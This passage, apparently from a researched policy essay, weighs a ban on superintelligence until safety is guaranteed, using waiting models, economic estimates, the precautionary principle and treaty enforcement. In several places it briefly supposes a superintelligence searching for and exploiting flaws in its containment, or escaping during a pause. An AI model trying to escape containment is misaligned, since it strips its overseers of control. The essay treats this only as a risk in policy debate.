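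It is also unclear which public has to agree. Finke notes that most countries outside the United States and Britain have little polling on limits to AI, yet a superintelligence could affect everyone. A legislative vote or a referendum would carry more authority than a poll, because officials would have to publish the question and the required majority in advance. But citizens of countries without frontier AI companies would have no vote unless a treaty gave them one.

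## What follows if safety cannot be guaranteed

If scientists never agree that a superintelligence is safe, a prohibition that can be lifted only with their agreement will never end. *Debating Superintelligence*, a DebateUS guide for student debaters, argues that the *Statement on Superintelligence* "functionally encodes a permanent ban" because nobody can cleanly meet the Statement's conditions.

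The argument has two premises. Developers may build superintelligence only if someone can guarantee that it is safe, and nobody can guarantee this. If both are true, developers must never build it. People who already want a permanent ban can accept that conclusion, but everyone else has to reject at least one premise. The first premise is stricter than the Statement, which requires consensus rather than a guarantee. The second can mean four different things.

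### Four versions of the premise

| Nobody can guarantee safety… | What could satisfy the condition | What the policy amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| yet | More research | A pause of unknown length |
| with present methods | A different way of building AI | A ban on one technology |
| for any superintelligence, because none would be controllable | Nothing | A permanent ban on something dangerous |
| because nobody could verify it, even if the system were safe | Nothing, unless the standard changes | A permanent ban on something that may be harmless |

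The first version is the easiest to defend. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that there is "no technical means in sight" for people to control AI more intelligent than themselves. He contrasts this with the first atomic bomb test, whose danger physicists had calculated beforehand. For AI, nobody knows what research would settle the question or how long it would take.

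Scher and colleagues hold something close to the second version, since they blame much of the danger on the way developers now train neural networks. But their treaty would make it hard to find an alternative, because it would restrict research on better algorithms and might later restrict other approaches to AI if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A treaty meant to last until a safer method is found would therefore need an exception for research into such methods.

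Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, defends the third version in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that because people cannot explain or predict even today's AI, they cannot hope to control something far more intelligent. His argument shows that the problem is hard, but not that nobody will ever solve it. The impossibility proofs don't show that either, since people can still prove that particular programs are safe.

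The fourth version is Roman Yampolskiy's claim that even if a system were safe, nobody could prove it. If he is right, researchers could spend decades making AI safer without meeting the condition. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent. That would be a valuable improvement, but neither figure would meet a requirement for a guarantee.

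### Accepting the ban, or changing the condition

One response is to accept a permanent ban on superintelligence and build narrower systems. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes banning superintelligence while other AI development continues for science, defence and the economy. He thinks that merely slowing progress towards superintelligence would not reduce the danger. Yampolskiy also favours narrow tools. A good example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but cannot run a company or break into a computer.

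How much people would give up under this response depends on what narrow systems can do. Scher and colleagues would allow self-driving cars and other specific applications, but they would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. People could keep using existing models. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, Ball describes a system that such a limit might prevent, one that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doubts that it would be as dangerous as Tegmark fears.

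Developers could instead build only systems designed for verification, as Dalrymple and colleagues and Tegmark and Omohundro propose. This could overcome the second version of the premise and, for some systems, the fourth. But nobody has written a specification for everything people want from a general-purpose AI, so for now these developers would mostly be building narrower systems too.

A third group would accept a tolerable risk instead of requiring a guarantee. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that in the real world nothing is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Tegmark takes a similar position in the debate, where he proposes that companies estimate a system's harms and benefits and that independent experts decide whether to approve it. Ball replies that aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine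 blade has the right composition, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone can write equivalent statements for something as general as advanced AI, and he expects industries threatened by AI to use the approval process to protect themselves.

Hunt rejects any solution that works only with some probability, because a superintelligence would find and exploit even the smallest flaw. This is a good objection to relying on containment. If the containment has a flaw and the system is searching for one, it may be almost certain to escape, even if random attempts would rarely find the flaw. The objection is weaker against relying on alignment, because if there is a 99 per cent chance that a system won't try to escape, there is the same chance that flaws in its containment won't matter.

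Governments could also set a time limit on the restriction and decide again when it expires, as Finke recommends. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be long enough. A time limit prevents the restriction from becoming permanent by default, but governments could still renew it indefinitely.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explains how AI development could be postponed indefinitely even if everyone wanted to proceed eventually. A swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may think "not yet" every time the moment comes. Political leaders might do the same with AI, especially if most of them were healthy enough to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries more about it happening under a single dominant power or an international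 body with wide discretion over timing.

Ball rejects the condition altogether. He told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the debate with Tegmark, he said that good standards come from experience, and that courts can compensate victims in the meantime. He would also put controls at physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He concedes that liability fails for the largest disasters. No AI company could pay for a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

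Tegmark agrees that societies learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes. He thinks this stops working once a technology is so powerful that a single mistake is too many, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs while regulators work out what rules are needed. Ball expects standards for AI to develop over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrives, Ball answered "Maybe". Ball's position is reasonable only if early superintelligence is unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe. He believes it is unlikely, and says he has not seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen.

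### A simple model of waiting

Accepting a tolerable risk instead of requiring a guarantee of safety raises the question of how long to keep reducing the risk. The following model illustrates this question with invented numbers.

Suppose that launching a system now has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. Waiting a year would lower that probability by d, but would cost a share c of the value at stake, because some people would die or go without the benefits in the meantime. Launching now preserves 1 − p of the value on average, and launching in a year preserves (1 − c)(1 − p + d). Waiting is therefore better if

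(1 − c)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p,

which is the same as

d > c(1 − p)/(1 − c).

If p is 10 per cent and c is 1 per cent, d has to exceed about 0.9 percentage points. A year of research would be just worth the delay if it lowered the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, but not if it lowered it only to 9.5 per cent.

Research usually solves the easier problems first. Suppose that each year removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers it from 10 to 8 per cent, and the fourth from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent. A fifth year would lower it by only 0.8 percentage points, while the loss from another year's delay would be as large as before. Under the rule, the launch would therefore come after four years, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

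| Share of the value that each year's delay costs | How long the rule says to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Not at all | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 4 years | 4.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 14 years | 0.4 per cent |
| One part in a million | 45 years | About 1 in 230,000 |

The risk at launch is above zero in every row, because any loss from waiting, however small, eventually exceeds the benefit of another year's research. Under this rule, the risk would reach zero only if waiting caused no loss or if researchers could remove all the remaining risk at once. At a risk of 4.1 per cent and a yearly loss of 1 per cent, it would be worth waiting at most about four years for a proof that removed all the risk.

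In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

### Why some people still want a guarantee

People who insist on a guarantee can accept the algebra but reject its assumptions. Many would say that c is much too large. If humanity could survive for millions of years, a year's delay gives up only a tiny share of what is at stake, so the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the second. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper for the conclusion that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count fully and the delays lower the risk of extinction. This supports waiting a long time, but it doesn't support requiring a guarantee.

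Others object to averaging the outcomes. They think it is wrong to impose even a small risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, however large the expected benefit. Applied strictly, this principle would forbid driving, so its defenders need to explain why AI is different. They usually answer that a driver endangers a few people who also benefit from roads, while an AI developer endangers everyone.

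The strongest reason to demand a guarantee may be practical. The rule requires a regulator to know whether a year's research will lower the risk by 0.8 or 1 percentage point, and no existing test could measure that difference. Even the hypothetical safety tests in one of Bostrom's models usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A company that wanted to launch could therefore choose estimates of p, d and c under which the rule would allow it. A demand for a guarantee is much harder to manipulate in this way, even if it is stricter than an ideal regulator would choose.

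The model also leaves out that a launch may be irreversible, while developers who wait can still launch next year. This difference matters most when developers would learn something by waiting. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and a year of testing would expose half of the dangerous ones. The year would lower the risk from 10% to 5%, but only if developers repaired or replaced the systems found to be dangerous.

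The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have studied irreversibility more formally. According to *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), they show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large costs and large benefits if the costs are partly irreversible. Their result supports waiting longer than the simple rule suggests, but it justifies only a temporary delay.

### How much risk the economic models accept

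Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks whether AI is worth using if it might cause extinction. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Society should keep using the AI until that ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

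If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, society should use the AI until the ratio rises from six to ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of income brings the same benefit, it takes 40 years. In that time, consumption would grow about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the limit is five. The ratio is already six, so society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

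In his second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The first row is very close to logarithmic utility, and in the other two, extra consumption loses its value much faster.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10 per cent and halves the death rate |
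|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

In the lower rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more of it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since dying of disease and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss.

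One of Jones's results comes close to supporting a requirement that safety be guaranteed. If future lives count almost as much as present ones and AI does not help people live longer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even for unlimited wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect, and the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of his examples. Because changing one assumption can move the result from nearly zero to above 90 per cent, the model is a poor basis for a legal limit and is more useful for showing what people disagree about.

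Jones treats the certain death of 10 per cent of people as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also suggests that it may be best to delay AI while research can still reduce the danger, and to apply his calculation once research can no longer do so.

Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, since everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer life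 expectancy unless the chance of extinction exceeds 97 per cent.

The result changes when people can wait for safer AI. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ the chance with it, and r the rate at which research reduces the danger. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk shrinks by 10 per cent of its remaining level each year, people should wait until it is about 19 per cent, which takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. If the risk halves each year, they should wait until it is about 3.4 per cent. The starting risk affects how long they wait but not the risk they should accept, unless it is already low enough to launch at once.

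These figures depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live, which gives a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. But he also says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population each year. The two rates differ because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the risk that justifies an early launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, so his basic timing model overstates the harm of a short delay.

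In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes safety research will go fastest once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly towards that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who could train another. Bostrom's plan is better if the system stays secure during the pause, and much worse if someone steals it or it escapes.

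In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In a note introducing the online version, he says he originally planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk too, and that deciding on the best date would require considering other important factors. Someone who cares equally about future generations could accept all his mathematics and still want to wait much longer.

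### The victims of precaution

Many defenders of a ban appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. Under the weaker form, which governments adopted in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something dangerous, and a policy requiring a guarantee of safety is an especially strict version of it.

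The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle contradicts itself, because precautions can also kill people. If regulators delay a drug until they are certain it is safe, patients who needed it may die, so the principle forbids the delay as well as the drug. By the same reasoning, delaying AI could also cause harm, so governments have no risk-free option. Bostrom adds that other technologies may also threaten human survival, and that superintelligence might help people manage them.

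The 170,000 daily deaths would count against a ban only if superintelligence would have prevented them and narrower AI would not. Tegmark thinks that self-driving cars alone could soon save more than a million lives a year. Narrower AI could also reduce the number of deaths that occur while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, they might reasonably wait 50 years, because that delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. Supporters of a ban therefore have a good reason to fund medical AI.

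Waiting would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to accept the risk. A prohibition designed by healthy people in rich countries could neglect their interests. But a launch would also risk the lives of those who have most to lose, including children.

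Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes, particularly when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as seems to be the case with superintelligence. But he also wants governments to consider the downsides of those precautions, so his argument supports strict limits more than an absolute requirement that safety be guaranteed.

### Countries outside the agreement

A country that waits gains little if another builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. An agreement between the United States and China alone might allow a pause of a couple of years.

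The waiting model can include this problem. Suppose that waiting a year would lower the risk of a careful country's system from 10 to 8 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a reckless country launches first, with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. The overall risk after waiting is then

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 50% = 10.1%.

A 5 per cent chance of being overtaken is enough to cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented too, but they show why supporters of a ban want it to cover every country.

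Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to defect, because a superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them because its leaders do not want to die. If a government remained unconvinced, treaty members would threaten military action and, as a last resort, take it.

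They concede that a state might take the chance if it saw a 95 per cent probability of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent probability of killing everyone. This is a large concession, because many AI researchers put the risk at around 5 per cent or lower, and a government could easily find some who agreed with it. Deterrence would then have to provide much of the restraint that shared fear was supposed to provide. Threatening military action to stop a data centre could itself start a war, particularly if the other country had nuclear weapons.

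Miotti and Browne suggest steps that could begin before the whole world agreed. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states. Miotti would have the United States and its allies make bilateral agreements, verify them through Western control over advanced chips, and deter everyone else. However, until the coalition included every country able to build superintelligence, a long wait for a guarantee would carry the risk calculated above.

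### Who would enforce the ban

Ball's main concern about a conditional policy is who would be allowed to continue the research. He argues that scientists cannot learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. Under a prohibition, only an officially approved group could do this. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world and could become what he calls a "global governmental cartel".

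This objection does not apply to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because no approved group would need to work on it. That may explain why Ball objected less to "never" than to "until proven safe". Under a conditional ban, someone has to search for the evidence that would end it. If that evidence cannot exist, the approved group could keep searching, and keep its special powers, indefinitely.

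Mowshowitz thinks Ball overlooks options other than building superintelligence as soon as possible or accepting a global organisation with unchecked power. Simeon, a supporter of the Statement whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Tegmark's proposed regulator would likewise judge companies' evidence without building anything itself. But these examples mostly concern products that one country can regulate on its own, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work everywhere.

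Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers their treaty would give them, such as tracking chips and monitoring researchers. They argue that racing ahead is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. To limit abuse, they would give several countries joint control, define the authorities' powers narrowly and make their work transparent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. Someone like Ball, who expects slower change and several competing companies, has less reason to accept a new authority to prevent a monopoly.

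Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. Their proposed treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips. If a dangerous system required 10,000 such chips today, it would require about 14 in six years and escape monitoring. To prevent that, they would restrict research on algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

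A five-year ban might need little more than inspections of data centres. A ban that lasted until someone produced a guarantee of safety could require governments to supervise researchers for generations. If the restrictions on research failed, governments could have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be possible and consider morally undesirable. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.
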